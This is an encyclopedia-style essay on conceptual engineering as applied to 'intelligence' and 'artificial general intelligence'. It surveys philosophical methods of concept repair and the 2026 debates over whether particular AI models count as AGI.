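# Conceptual engineering of "intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence"

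## What conceptual engineering is and why it is applied to intelligence

Conceptual engineering is the deliberate assessment and redesign of concepts. Philosophers who practise it describe what people mean by a word such as "knowledge" or "race", but they also ask whether people would do better to mean something else by it, and some try to bring about the change. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually refers to AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Both "intelligence" and "AGI" have become candidates for conceptual engineering because people who agree about what a machine can do still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

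A dispute of this sort broke out on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize foundation had tested the model on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions, so that it has to work out the goal and how the environment works. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that, with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning state between requests, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

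Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed his press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society observed that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, considered the same results in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He accepted reports that the model was a genuine advance and called its success on a foundation's test "great and impressive", but denied that it proved AGI. The foundation did not claim AGI either, as 吴 reported in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026).

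Nobody in this exchange disputed the scores, but some of the disagreement was still factual. Marcus wrote that nobody knew how robust the model's abilities were, and he expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Further testing can settle that. OpenAI's own results were already mixed, with 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, whose tasks are closer to ordinary office work. But even complete test results could leave open whether the system was AGI. Suppose they showed what the field calls a jagged profile, with ability far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. Whether such a system is AGI depends on how much unevenness the word "general" allows, which test scores cannot determine.

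Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models because people can ask a machine that has language to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks AGI has not come yet, since a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better after reading far less. Agüera y Arcas requires only breadth and Bach also requires efficient learning, so they disagree over what counts as AGI rather than over a hidden fact about the models. Marcus added another requirement that November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but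 said it was not AGI, because AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it.

Philosophers call a disagreement a verbal dispute when it exists only because the parties use a word differently. If Agüera y Arcas and Bach had only a verbal dispute, they could end it by saying "broad AI" and "frugal learner" instead of "AGI". Probably neither would settle for this, because the term "AGI" influences how a lot of money is spent and frightens many people, so it matters who gets to apply it and to what. A dispute that looks factual but is really about how people ought to use a word is called a metalinguistic negotiation. People who take part in one openly and give reasons are already doing some conceptual engineering.

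### From analysis to redesign

Philosophers have traditionally answered questions like "what is knowledge?" with conceptual analysis. They think of real or invented cases, ask whether the word applies, and look for a definition that fits their judgments. Isaac, in *How To Conceptually Engineer Conceptual Engineering?*, describes conceptual engineering as a move from asking which concepts people have to asking which they should have, and from what a concept is to what it does. A concept's function is the job it does, or is meant to do. For "AGI", the possible functions include measuring progress, forecasting, and triggering a rule in a law or contract.

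In *Two Kinds of Conceptual Engineering*, Veit and Browning (2026) give the example of Brian and Alex, who want to invite family to their wedding. Brian's list includes distant relatives who live near their home in New York, while Alex does not regard even genealogically close relatives, who are scattered across Europe, as family. They have to decide what they want the category for, because the ordinary meaning of "family" allows both uses.

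Veit and Browning also doubt that anyone ever only analyses a concept, because clarifying it requires choosing which of its uses matter. The AGI Society's report on Astra supports their view. It compares the model's results with a long list of proposed tests, from Alan Turing's imitation game to ten tasks that Marcus devised with Miles Brundage, where success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. These tests measure different abilities, so anyone who gives one more weight than another has begun to design the concept as well as describe it.

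The philosopher Sally Haslanger gave the distinction its most influential form in *Gender and Race* (2000), which separates three inquiries that a question of the form "what is X?" may call for. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Haslanger on Race and Gender* summarise them. In a conceptual inquiry, we ask what our concept of X is, and we answer by reflective equilibrium, adjusting a general definition and our judgements about particular cases until they fit each other. In a descriptive inquiry, we ask what kind of thing in the world, if any, our use of the word tracks, and we answer by investigating the world, as chemists did with water. In the third kind, we ask what the point of having the concept is and which concept would serve that point best. Haslanger first called this analytical inquiry and later ameliorative inquiry, which is now the usual name.

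All three kinds of inquiry, conceptual, descriptive and ameliorative, can be applied to AGI. Someone who surveys how engineers and newspaper readers use the label is doing conceptual inquiry. Agüera y Arcas's argument is mostly descriptive. He holds that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it opens the way to a much broader capacity. If he is right, there is a real division between machines that have language and machines that lack it, and "AGI" might refer to that division. An ameliorative inquirer would accept the division and then ask whether it is the one people need a word for.

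Haslanger's own use of the method shows how far it can depart from ordinary meaning. She wanted concepts useful to feminist and antiracist projects. So she defined women, roughly, as the people a society subordinates because of observed or imagined bodily features that it connects with a female role in reproduction, and men as the people it privileges because of features it connects with a male role. Her account of race has the same structure, but the bodily features are those that people connect with geographical origins.

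On Haslanger's definition, a female person whom nobody subordinates on these grounds is not a woman, though few speakers use the word that way. A philosopher doing conceptual analysis would treat this case as a counterexample and give up the definition. The case does not refute Haslanger's definition, because she meant it to make a pattern of injustice visible rather than to capture common usage. In a passage that the MIT OpenCourseWare notes quote, she holds that the world by itself cannot settle what gender and race are, and that people have to decide. Critics can still object, but they have to argue that the purpose is bad or that the definition serves it badly. Haslanger considered one such objection herself, that any definition of gender or race will either assume a false commonality or marginalize some people. Similarly, if someone proposes a definition of AGI to change what people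 call AGI, a clash with current usage does not refute it, though it may make the proposal much harder to carry out.

### Repairing concepts and making new ones

Philosophers disagree about how much the name "conceptual engineering" should cover. Herman Cappelen's *Fixing Language* (2018) defines it as a kind of repair, the assessment and improvement of "our deficient representational devices". A representational device is anything people use to represent the world, though in practice the discussion is about words and concepts. In their introduction to *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020), Cappelen and David Plunkett list the defects that philosophers have found in such devices. Semantic defects include incoherent or incomplete meanings. Cognitive defects make people reason badly, theoretical defects hold up research in some field, and other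 defects do moral or political harm.

Critics of "AGI" could make a case under most of these headings. If two executives can announce AGI without defining it, and nobody can show from the word's meaning that they are wrong, the meaning may well be incomplete. 吴 warns against treating a score of 99.9% on a test called ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9% of AGI. The temptation to do so looks like a cognitive defect, and the test's name doesn't help prevent the mistake.

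David Chalmers (2020), in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, defines conceptual engineering more broadly, as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts. Bridge engineers build new bridges as well as repair old ones, and he argues that conceptual engineering likewise includes creating new concepts as well as repairing existing ones. Designing a concept means proposing a definition, or perhaps a set of model cases. Evaluating it means judging how well it serves its purposes. Implementing it means getting a community to use a word with the proposed meaning, which Chalmers regards as by far the hardest part.

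Chalmers's broader definition relies on a distinction between creating concepts and repairing them. One of his examples of creation is Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, which brought together wrongs that people had overlooked and was not meant to fix an older concept. Haslanger's work on "woman" is repair, since a defective concept was already in use. The border between the two is not sharp. New York State built a new Tappan Zee Bridge beside the old one to replace it, and Chalmers counts this as repair, even though the bridge was new, because the point was to fix what was there before. By the same reasoning, a new concept introduced to replace AGI is a repair.

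Chalmers also distinguishes two kinds of redesign by the word they use. Same-word redesign, which he calls homonymous, gives an existing word a new meaning. Reformers did this with "marriage" when they extended it to same-sex couples. He thinks they were right to prefer it to "civil union", because "marriage" already had legal roles and associations that no new term could match. New-word redesign, which he calls heteronymous, gives the new concept its own word or prefix. Ned Block did this when he separated several strands in the notion of consciousness and named one of them "access consciousness", without redefining "consciousness" itself.

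Chalmers thinks the choice between redefining an old word and coining a new one hardly matters for theory, since whatever one can say with the old word one can also say with a new one. In practice it matters a good deal. An old word has prestige, but many speakers go on using it in the old way, so several meanings circulate at once. A new word avoids this confusion but is harder to spread. It is also less open to P. F. Strawson's complaint that redefinition merely changes the subject, because someone who coins a term can readily admit to changing the subject.

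Conceptual engineering descends from explication, Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish with the class Pisces. Chalmers traces the phrase "conceptual engineering" to Richard Creath, who applied it to Carnap in 1990.

### Four things to do with a defective concept

In the introduction to Burgess and colleagues' volume, Cappelen and Plunkett name four basic options for someone who finds a defect in a concept: live with the defect, improve the concept, replace it for certain purposes or in certain contexts, or abandon it.

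People take four positions on the words "intelligence" and "AGI". Some would leave both as they are. Others want to improve the definitions but differ over what the words should be used for, since a definition that suits scientific measurement may not suit decisions about safety and policy. A third group proposes new terms, either to use alongside "AGI" or to replace it. A fourth would stop using the words.

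Isaac counts preserving a concept after evaluating it as a strategy in its own right, and anyone making a good case for keeping "AGI" as it stands would have to explain what the word does well. Replacement need not be total either. Cappelen and Plunkett's qualification about purposes and contexts allows for Chalmers's concept pluralism, the view that several concepts associated with one word can each be worth keeping for different purposes.

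Cappelen argues, as Isaac reports, that any concept could have turned out differently, and that there is no reason to think the one people ended up with is the best available. This is a reason to examine "intelligence", but it applies just as much to "soup", and it doesn't show that changing either concept would improve it. More specific reasons to suspect that "intelligence" is defective have to come from cases like the Astra dispute, in which informed people attach incompatible requirements to the same word and large decisions depend on the label.

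### The word, the concept and the machine

The word "AGI", the concept it expresses, and the machines it is applied to are three different things. The concept is what a speaker uses to sort the systems that qualify as AGI from those that don't, and Agüera y Arcas and Bach use the same word for different concepts. Redefinition can change the word or the concept but not the machines' abilities, so Astra scores 62.7% with the standard set-up whatever we call it.

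One difference between AGI and marriage is that a legislature can change who is married by redefining marriage, whereas a new definition of AGI does not make a model any better at office work. The new definition can still change which contract terms take effect or which headline a newspaper prints.

Distinguishing the word from the concept also helps with the four options, because a community can drop the word and keep the concept under another name, or keep the word and use it for a new concept. Chalmers notes that some words are so odious or ambiguous that people would do better without them, but that the concepts they express do not always have the same problem. "AGI is a useless term" and "there is nothing worth calling general intelligence" are therefore separate claims. Evidence for the first, such as the many ways speakers use "AGI", is weak evidence for the second.

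Conceptual engineers disagree about what a concept is. Cappelen prefers to avoid talking about concepts and instead talks about changing the extension and intension of expressions. The extension of "AGI" is the set of things it applies to; its intension is the rule that determines what it would apply to in any possible situation. Isaac thinks this approach is self-defeating in a field that calls itself conceptual engineering, and he wants a psychological account of the concepts people actually think with. Cappelen would count a reform of "AGI" as successful if the term came to apply to different things, whereas Isaac would look for a change in how people think about machines.

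### Concepts for science and concepts for social ends

Whether redesigning a concept improves it depends on the concept's purpose. Veit and Browning distinguish two sets of standards that philosophers often conflate. For scientific purposes, a good concept is measurable, has explanatory power and agrees with the best current understanding of the world. For moral or political purposes, they ask whether using the concept promotes goods such as rights, wellbeing or justice. The procedure is the same in both cases, and many concepts must serve both kinds of purpose at once.

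The standards can conflict. Veit and Browning take an example from the philosopher of science Ian Hacking. "Child abuse" once had a precise, operational definition as "battered child syndrome", but over the years people extended it to more kinds of treatment that they condemned. This gave the term greater moral reach but left researchers without a phenomenon about which they could make scientific generalisations. Researchers who study farm animals disagree about whether keeping sows in stalls is acceptable, partly because they hold different concepts of welfare and so measure different things when they all believe they are measuring welfare.

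Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 raise a similar difficulty. 吴 points out that both are true, but 62.7% is closer to a measurement of the model alone, while 99.9% belongs to a whole system that OpenAI had specially tuned. A scientist comparing models has reason to care more about the lower score, and an official who wants to know what a product can do once customers have it, adapters included, about the higher one. If each builds a concept of general intelligence around the score that matters to their work, they may classify the same model differently without either being wrong.

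Veit and Browning think "health" may have to split into two concepts, because a biologist's notion of dysfunction and a judgement about which conditions deserve treatment have to meet such different demands. For animal welfare they favour a single concept where possible, because moral decisions depend so heavily on scientific findings, which would be of no use if they concerned something other than what the decisions are about. AGI looks more like animal welfare in this respect. A law that attached duties to AGI would need tests to determine which systems it covered, and those tests come from researchers with purposes of their own.

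Some uses of the word fit neither set of standards. 吴 argues that announcements of AGI have become a way to shape what investors and markets expect. A term with a vague threshold may serve that purpose very well. Haslanger's account of ameliorative inquiry refers to the legitimate purposes people might have in using a category. The word "legitimate" implies that a concept can serve a purpose well and still be a bad concept, because nobody should have had that purpose.

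### Where the term "AGI" came from

The term "artificial general intelligence" is itself an example of redesign by introducing a new term. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts its history. John McCarthy named "artificial intelligence" for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which aimed to give machines the whole of human intelligence. By about 2000, people were using the phrase for chess programs and spam filters. In 2001, a group of researchers who wanted to revive the original ambition planned a book together but could not agree on a title. They rejected one that meant "real AI", and nobody liked "synthetic intelligence". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested on a mailing list that they call the study of machines with general ability "artificial general intelligence". After a discussion that included Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the group settled on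 the name in 2002. It became the title of the book, which Springer published some years later, and of a series of workshops that began in 2006.

Legg was not the first to use the term "artificial general intelligence". Mark Gubrud, a physicist, had used it in a 1997 paper on automated arms production and the risks of technology. The paper went unnoticed until around 2005, when Gubrud said in an online discussion that the term was his. The term therefore has two independent origins, but only Legg's had a community behind it. Musser traces that community to the 1990s, a lean period for AI research when, as Ben Goertzel remembers it, "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked of building thinking machines. If both accounts are right, the community existed before it adopted the term.

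People in those circles used "general" to distinguish a system from programs that did one thing, and they treated its level of ability as a separate matter. A pocket calculator is narrow even though it is superhuman at arithmetic, and the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate. The pioneers expected machines to pass the human level eventually, but Goertzel calls that level "an arbitrary point".

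The meaning of "AGI" changed as companies adopted the term. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which makes a level of performance and some independence part of the definition. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in an essay that AGI, in something closer to the older sense, already existed. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now use the term for what the pioneers would have called superintelligence, or to ask whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

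The term "AGI" also had legal force for a time, as a trigger in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In September 2026, a reporter asked Brockman whether the company was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had that contractual role and, Siegler notes, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept."

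## The case for leaving "intelligence" and "AGI" as they are

People can use a vague word well. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose before he is bald, yet speakers rarely disagree about who is bald and don't need a better concept of baldness. Those who would leave "intelligence" and "AGI" alone think these words are vague in the same harmless way. In their view, disputes about machines arise mostly because people add requirements that the words never had, and the existing concepts are good enough without those requirements.

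Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the best-known argument of this kind in a February 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. Two of them are philosophers, and the other two work on machine learning and linguistics. They conclude that current large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are generally intelligent.

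### The argument from clear cases

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), but they do not think this matters, because people recognise clear cases without knowing where the boundary lies. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not, although it calculates better than any human.

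From such cases, and from imagined ones such as aliens and oracles, they infer that the concept requires both breadth and depth. Breadth means abilities in many domains, from mathematics and language to practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within those domains. A system has enough of both if it compares well with individual people, who are the clear cases.

Johnson, in an article for the University of California San Diego, lists four requirements for general intelligence that Chen and colleagues reject. They argue that it does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes even in their own fields, or universal mastery, since nobody can do every cognitive task, or superintelligence, which no human has. They also deny that a system has to work as a human mind does. Every person meets this last requirement, so Chen and colleagues give a different argument against it.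 They argue that people would credit an alien with intelligence if it talked to them by radio, whatever its brain was like.

Chen and colleagues answer more specific objections in much the same way. LLMs invent facts, but people have false memories and still count as intelligent. LLMs need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. LLMs have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. LLMs act only when prompted, but so did the oracle at Delphi, if it is understood as a system that answered questions accurately. Speed and profitability matter to companies, but Chen and colleagues regard them as possible products of intelligence, not as part of it.

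We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, and Chen and colleagues would judge machines by the same standard. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, and in a study from March 2025 judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. In their judgement, the best models had reached the first two tiers, and requiring the third would disqualify nearly all humans. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current LLMs have it too.

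### Whether this clarifies the concept or changes it

Much of the argument does describe how people already talk. Early AGI researchers also used "general" to mean breadth. The writer Robin Sloan read the word the same way a month before the *Nature* comment appeared (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Sloan's view, generality had arrived, even if nobody could say exactly when, because engineers had built each earlier landmark system for one purpose, whereas language models turned out to have much wider uses.

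The claim that general intelligence doesn't require a body is harder to accept as a description of ordinary usage. In the discussion on Daily Nous, Daniel Story pointed out that the starting definition measures a system against what humans can do, and humans do some cognitive tasks by moving about and handling things. When critics bring up these tasks, Chen and colleagues call it an anthropocentric bias to require them, although their own definition was anthropocentric. Will Conner added that the radio alien shows at most that a disembodied thing could be intelligent, not that it would be *generally* intelligent. Chen and colleagues could reply that controlling one's limbs is not a cognitive task, but ordinary usage hardly settles which tasks are cognitive.

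Autonomy raises a similar problem. A contributor to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argued that in a truly open-ended situation nobody has specified the task. A system that waits for instructions leaves its user to work out what is worth doing, so the generality belongs to the user. Another contributor replied that this may reflect the products more than the technology, since companies want predictable models and researchers have already experimented with agents that generate their own goals. That may well be right about what LLMs could become, but it doesn't settle whether a system without goals of its own is generally intelligent now. Chen and colleagues answer that question by choosing one reading of "general".

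Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature* that the choice amounts to a redefinition. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they write that "AGI" originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. High scores on standard tests are poor evidence of this ability, because companies can train models on similar material. Agreement between models' answers and people's can also mislead. In one experiment, people and LLMs often agreed when classifying news sources by reliability, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts.

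The experiment is a good reason to distrust output alone. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also held that models had solved isolated open problems in mathematics, including some posed by Paul Erdős, mainly by recombining known techniques, but that judgement covers only the results available when they wrote. Their history is also selective. The pioneers did not regard "general intelligence" as fully defined, and Legg and Hutter were defining intelligence in agents, which are assumed to have goals. When Quattrociocchi and colleagues list autonomous, goal-directed behaviour among the original standards for AGI, they pick one strand of early usage, much as Chen and colleagues pick another.

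*Turing cycles* (2026), a post on the philosopher P. D. Magnus's blog, objects to the move from "general intelligence" to "AGI". "AGI" now brings to mind C-3PO and Commander Data, so listeners who hear that it has arrived may expect much more than Chen and colleagues claim, even though Chen and colleagues distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence. This is a reason to treat the two terms separately, since "general intelligence" might be usable as it stands even if "AGI" is not. But according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), psychometricians, who study mental testing, already have a definition of "general intelligence" that the debate about AI has largely ignored.

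### Evidence from behaviour

Several critics accept that LLMs perform well but deny that performance is enough for intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, used the old counterexample of a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input. The table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He also denied that it is biased to treat humans and machines differently. Shoppers can recognize fruit in a grocery at a glance, but they would look harder if they knew that people had spent years manufacturing imitation fruit. Similarly, our judgement of a person's answer depends on whether they consulted a phone.

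Maudlin seems to be right about ordinary practice, and his look-up table refutes any definition of intelligence purely in terms of behaviour. It is a weaker objection to the view that behaviour is evidence of intelligence. Chen and colleagues say that no single test is decisive and that evidence accumulates, so facts about how a system works can also count. Maudlin adds that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

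*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another reply in *Nature*, objects to treating people and LLMs as two comparable black boxes. It argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do, whereas we can explain what LLMs do as the statistical prediction of tokens (pieces of text), without referring to understanding. One objection is that, by this standard, people would seem to lose their claim to intelligence if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons. It is also doubtful how much token prediction explains. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

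Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, thinks it is circular to test whether LLMs think by looking at their language. Engineers optimise LLMs to produce language that looks thoughtful, so such language cannot show that they think. This objection is strongest for conversation and weakest for tasks with an independent check; Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't. He regards "AGI" as a choice of category, to be judged by whether the name helps people see the system clearly. He is then asking what a good concept would do rather than what the existing one covers.

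If clarification were enough, competent speakers who reflect on the same cases should roughly agree, but these critics disagree even about what Chen and colleagues have left out. A defender of the existing words can reasonably explain this by saying that intelligence may be a cluster concept, an idea mentioned by a contributor to Leiter Reports. A cluster concept applies to anything that has enough of a group of features, none of them strictly necessary. People agree about humans and calculators because humans have all the features and calculators have almost none, but they disagree about LLMs, which have some. This explanation answers the charge that the concept is incoherent, but it creates a problem for Chen and colleagues, because a cluster concept may not settle whether LLMs are intelligent.

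### The Bay Area

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI with the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Travellers who are far away can head for the Bay Area even though its boundaries are vague, and they begin to argue about whether they have arrived only as they get close. If the concept of AGI is merely vague and machines are getting close to it, we should expect disagreement about AGI to grow, so the growing disagreement does not show that the concept was incoherent all along.

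Irving's comparison fits how people first used the term. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know whether Santa Cruz belongs to the Bay Area, and researchers in 2005 didn't need an exact threshold to distinguish their aim from building a better chess program. Toner, in *The term “AGI” is almost useless at this point*, similarly calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related points. Like Irving, she thinks the fuzziness did little harm when the cloud was distant, but she concludes that the term has lost most of its usefulness now that the cloud is close. Irving's comparison doesn't rule this out, because a term can be coherent and still be too vague for the distinctions people now need to make. The comparison doesn't show that the concept was coherent, either, since disagreement would also grow if people had meant incompatible things from the start and had only now met cases that exposed it.

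A more serious difficulty with the Bay Area analogy is that the area's towns are close together, so anyone who reaches one is near the rest. A dispute about the boundary concerns only the last few miles of a long trip. AGI would be like this if machines improved evenly. Toner recalls that people once imagined AI progressing from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human. Had that happened, AI might have met all the competing definitions at about the same time. But AI's capabilities are "very jagged", as Todd writes in *Do we already have AGI?*. A system can satisfy Chen and colleagues' definition while falling well short of one that requires employers to prefer an AI to a human for almost any job. People who used "AGI" in these two senses had different goals in mind, which was hard to notice while both were far off.

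AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* raises the further objection that AGI would mark no discontinuity in the nature or effects of AI systems. If so, a company's announcement of AGI would give nobody a reason to act. This counts against using AGI as a milestone, but not against Irving's comparison with the Bay Area, which is a real place even though nothing changes abruptly at its edge. The comparison fails only if the abilities people associate with AGI are too scattered to form one region, and the uneven abilities of current models suggest that they may be.

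### Concepts that travel

Martin Stokhof, a philosopher of language, has a different reason for leaving concepts alone. In *On Travelling Concepts* (2025), he argues that many concepts have no single correct version for a conceptual engineer to find. People use the concept of explanation when they discuss why a friend is angry, interpret an experiment or teach calculus. Its features differ slightly between these settings because different things are relevant in each, and it would be strange to call one version real and the others defective. Stokhof calls these travelling concepts. They cannot mean just anything, because nature, including our own bodies, limits which practices are possible, and a practice has to have a point.

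Stokhof's main example is understanding. We say that both a pupil and a mathematics professor understand calculus, but we hold them to different standards. Understanding, like tallness, comes in degrees and is relative to a comparison class. Stokhof thinks that conceptual analysts treat "do these systems understand?" as a yes-or-no question, and that conceptual engineers want to make it one. He expects the answer to depend on how far AI systems come to take part in human practices. If people accept them as participants, he expects the concept to change somewhat to fit them, without anyone redefining it.

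Stokhof also asks what gives conceptual engineers their authority, and how they would get people to adopt their concepts. But his account of the field is too narrow. Chalmers, for example, is happy to keep several concepts and does not look for a uniquely correct set. Stokhof allows people to fix a concept by decision for a scientific theory or a contract. He rejects a single master definition for every setting, and many conceptual engineers could agree with him.

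His discussion of calculators raises a problem for Chen and colleagues. He agrees that a calculator is not intelligent, however powerful it is, but he thinks this is because it lacks autonomy. It follows rules that we gave it and never departs from them in the intelligible ways that we value in people. Chen and colleagues instead think the calculator falls short because its ability is narrow, and they explicitly deny that intelligence requires autonomy. Agreement about clear cases therefore cannot settle which explanation belongs to the concept, and people who agree about them can still disagree about LLMs, which have breadth but, on most accounts, little autonomy.

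Stokhof's view also suits "intelligence" better than "AGI". People have long applied "intelligence" in schools, courts and everyday talk, and those practices govern how it is used. "AGI" has been in use for only a quarter of a century, mostly among researchers, companies and journalists. Stokhof notes that it has no accepted definition, and that even "smarter than humans" leaves open which humans are meant and whether the task is coding or consoling a sick child.

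### When a sound concept meets a new case

A defender of the existing words can say that "intelligence" served people well for a long time. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, accept claims of this kind but argue that even a concept without defects may need attention. They distinguish amelioration, which improves a deficient concept, from adaptation, which keeps a system of concepts working when technology changes what people have to deal with.

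Hopster and Löhr's historical example is the concept of death. By the 1960s, mechanical ventilators could keep some patients with no significant brain activity breathing indefinitely. Doctors and families did not know whether these patients were dead, or whether switching off the machine would be killing. The new concept of brain death, along with ethical codes to guide doctors, resolved the uncertainty. The concept filled what Hopster and Löhr call a conceptual gap rather than correcting an old mistake, since nobody had needed it before the ventilator. In a conceptual overlap, by contrast, two existing concepts both seem to fit the new thing, as "agent" and "object" may both seem to fit an AI system. In a misalignment, a concept is available but using it works against people's aims. Critics of a 2023 open letter on AI risk raised this kind of problem when they objected that describing LLMs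 as agents draws responsibility away from the companies that build them.

"Intelligence" looks like a good candidate for adaptation. In people, many abilities occur together, so anyone who could solve very hard mathematics problems could probably also manage routine office work. The word supported that inference, and listeners relied on it. The inference can fail badly for a machine, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, which did far better on such problems than on office tasks. A contributor to Leiter Reports made the point with Wittgenstein's example of "game", a word that people use easily but cannot define. Suppose that aliens arrive whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. We could argue for years about whether rock-staring is a game, when we need a new category. "AGI" is slightly different because its inventors made it for machines, though not for machines with such uneven abilities.

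None of this requires a new definition of "intelligence". The concept of brain death let people go on using "dead" and "alive" as before. Hopster and Löhr count preserving a concept as one kind of adaptation. Some ethicists, for instance, want to keep love tied to emotions and intentions, so that a robot that merely behaves lovingly does not qualify. But preservation takes effort. Hopster and Löhr expect that the behavioural notion of love would probably spread if the matter were left to companies that sell robots, since they would profit from it. AI companies have a similar interest in "AGI", and some of their leaders already announce its arrival without defining it. Anyone who wants the term to keep its present meaning would have to contest such announcements and say what that meaning is.

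## Redefining the words for scientific measurement

Many AI researchers would keep the words "intelligence" and "AGI" but redefine them so that they can be measured. Knowing that humans are intelligent and calculators are not is little help to a scientist who wants to know whether this year's model is more intelligent than last year's, and by how much. Researchers who have redefined the words typically find a defect in the ordinary concept, keep the part they can test and drop the rest, but they disagree about which part to keep.

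### Turing's game

Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He refused to answer it by studying how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", because that would mean a Gallup poll could settle the matter, which he thought absurd. He replaced it with a question about a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine.

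Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, reads this replacement as an early piece of conceptual engineering. He argues that a poll would confuse how people talk with how they should talk. We say that the sun sets without believing that it circles the earth, and what we say about machines is no better guide to whether they think. Turing's objection to the word "thinking" was that it is ambiguous. Ludwig Wittgenstein had gone further and suggested that "a machine thinks" is somehow nonsensical, like asking whether the number 3 has a colour. If Wittgenstein was right about the ordinary concept, nobody could investigate machine thinking until the concept changed.

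Turing kept the flexible use of language as a criterion. Descartes had held that no mechanism could use words as people do to express their thoughts, and Turing treated this ability as enough for intelligence. The standard is demanding because an open conversation can turn to chess, translation or mathematics. He also kept the judgement of ordinary people, and in 1952 he suggested a jury of people who were not experts on machines. He dropped any requirement about the machine's body, which the typed messages hide, and did not require the machine to produce its answers the way a person would.

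Many readers have taken the game for an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure for measuring it. If plain operationalism were right, intelligence would be whatever the game detects, and there would be nothing further to discover about it. Miłkowski thinks this misreads Turing, who said he did not want to define thinking. Turing gave a formal definition of "computability" in the 1930s but offered nothing comparable for intelligence. The game can also serve much of its purpose without anyone playing it. Miłkowski calls it an intuition pump, Daniel Dennett's term for a thought experiment that draws out people's intuitions. Readers who can imagine a machine winning have already granted that machine intelligence is conceivable, and Turing could then invite them to look for a theory of it.

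Miłkowski partly accepts the operational reading. He ran a computer analysis of Turing's writings and found that the terms Turing used most similarly to "definition" were "test" and "example". He concludes that the imitation game comes "very close to being an operational definition", although Turing wanted it to prepare the way for a theory, not to replace one.

If that is right, the game was not designed to measure intelligence, and it works poorly for researchers who use it that way. The result depends on the judges, who often disagree. Nobody can break the conversation into parts and measure a model's improvement on each. When most judges took GPT-4.5 for the human, nobody could tell from the result what the model still lacked.

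### From skill to efficiency in acquiring skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted a definition of intelligence that specified what to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objects that Turing's game leaves the measuring to human judges who have no clear definition themselves. But he mainly criticizes benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers compare systems. Benchmarks measure skill, and developers can raise a system's skill as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or by training on enough examples of it.

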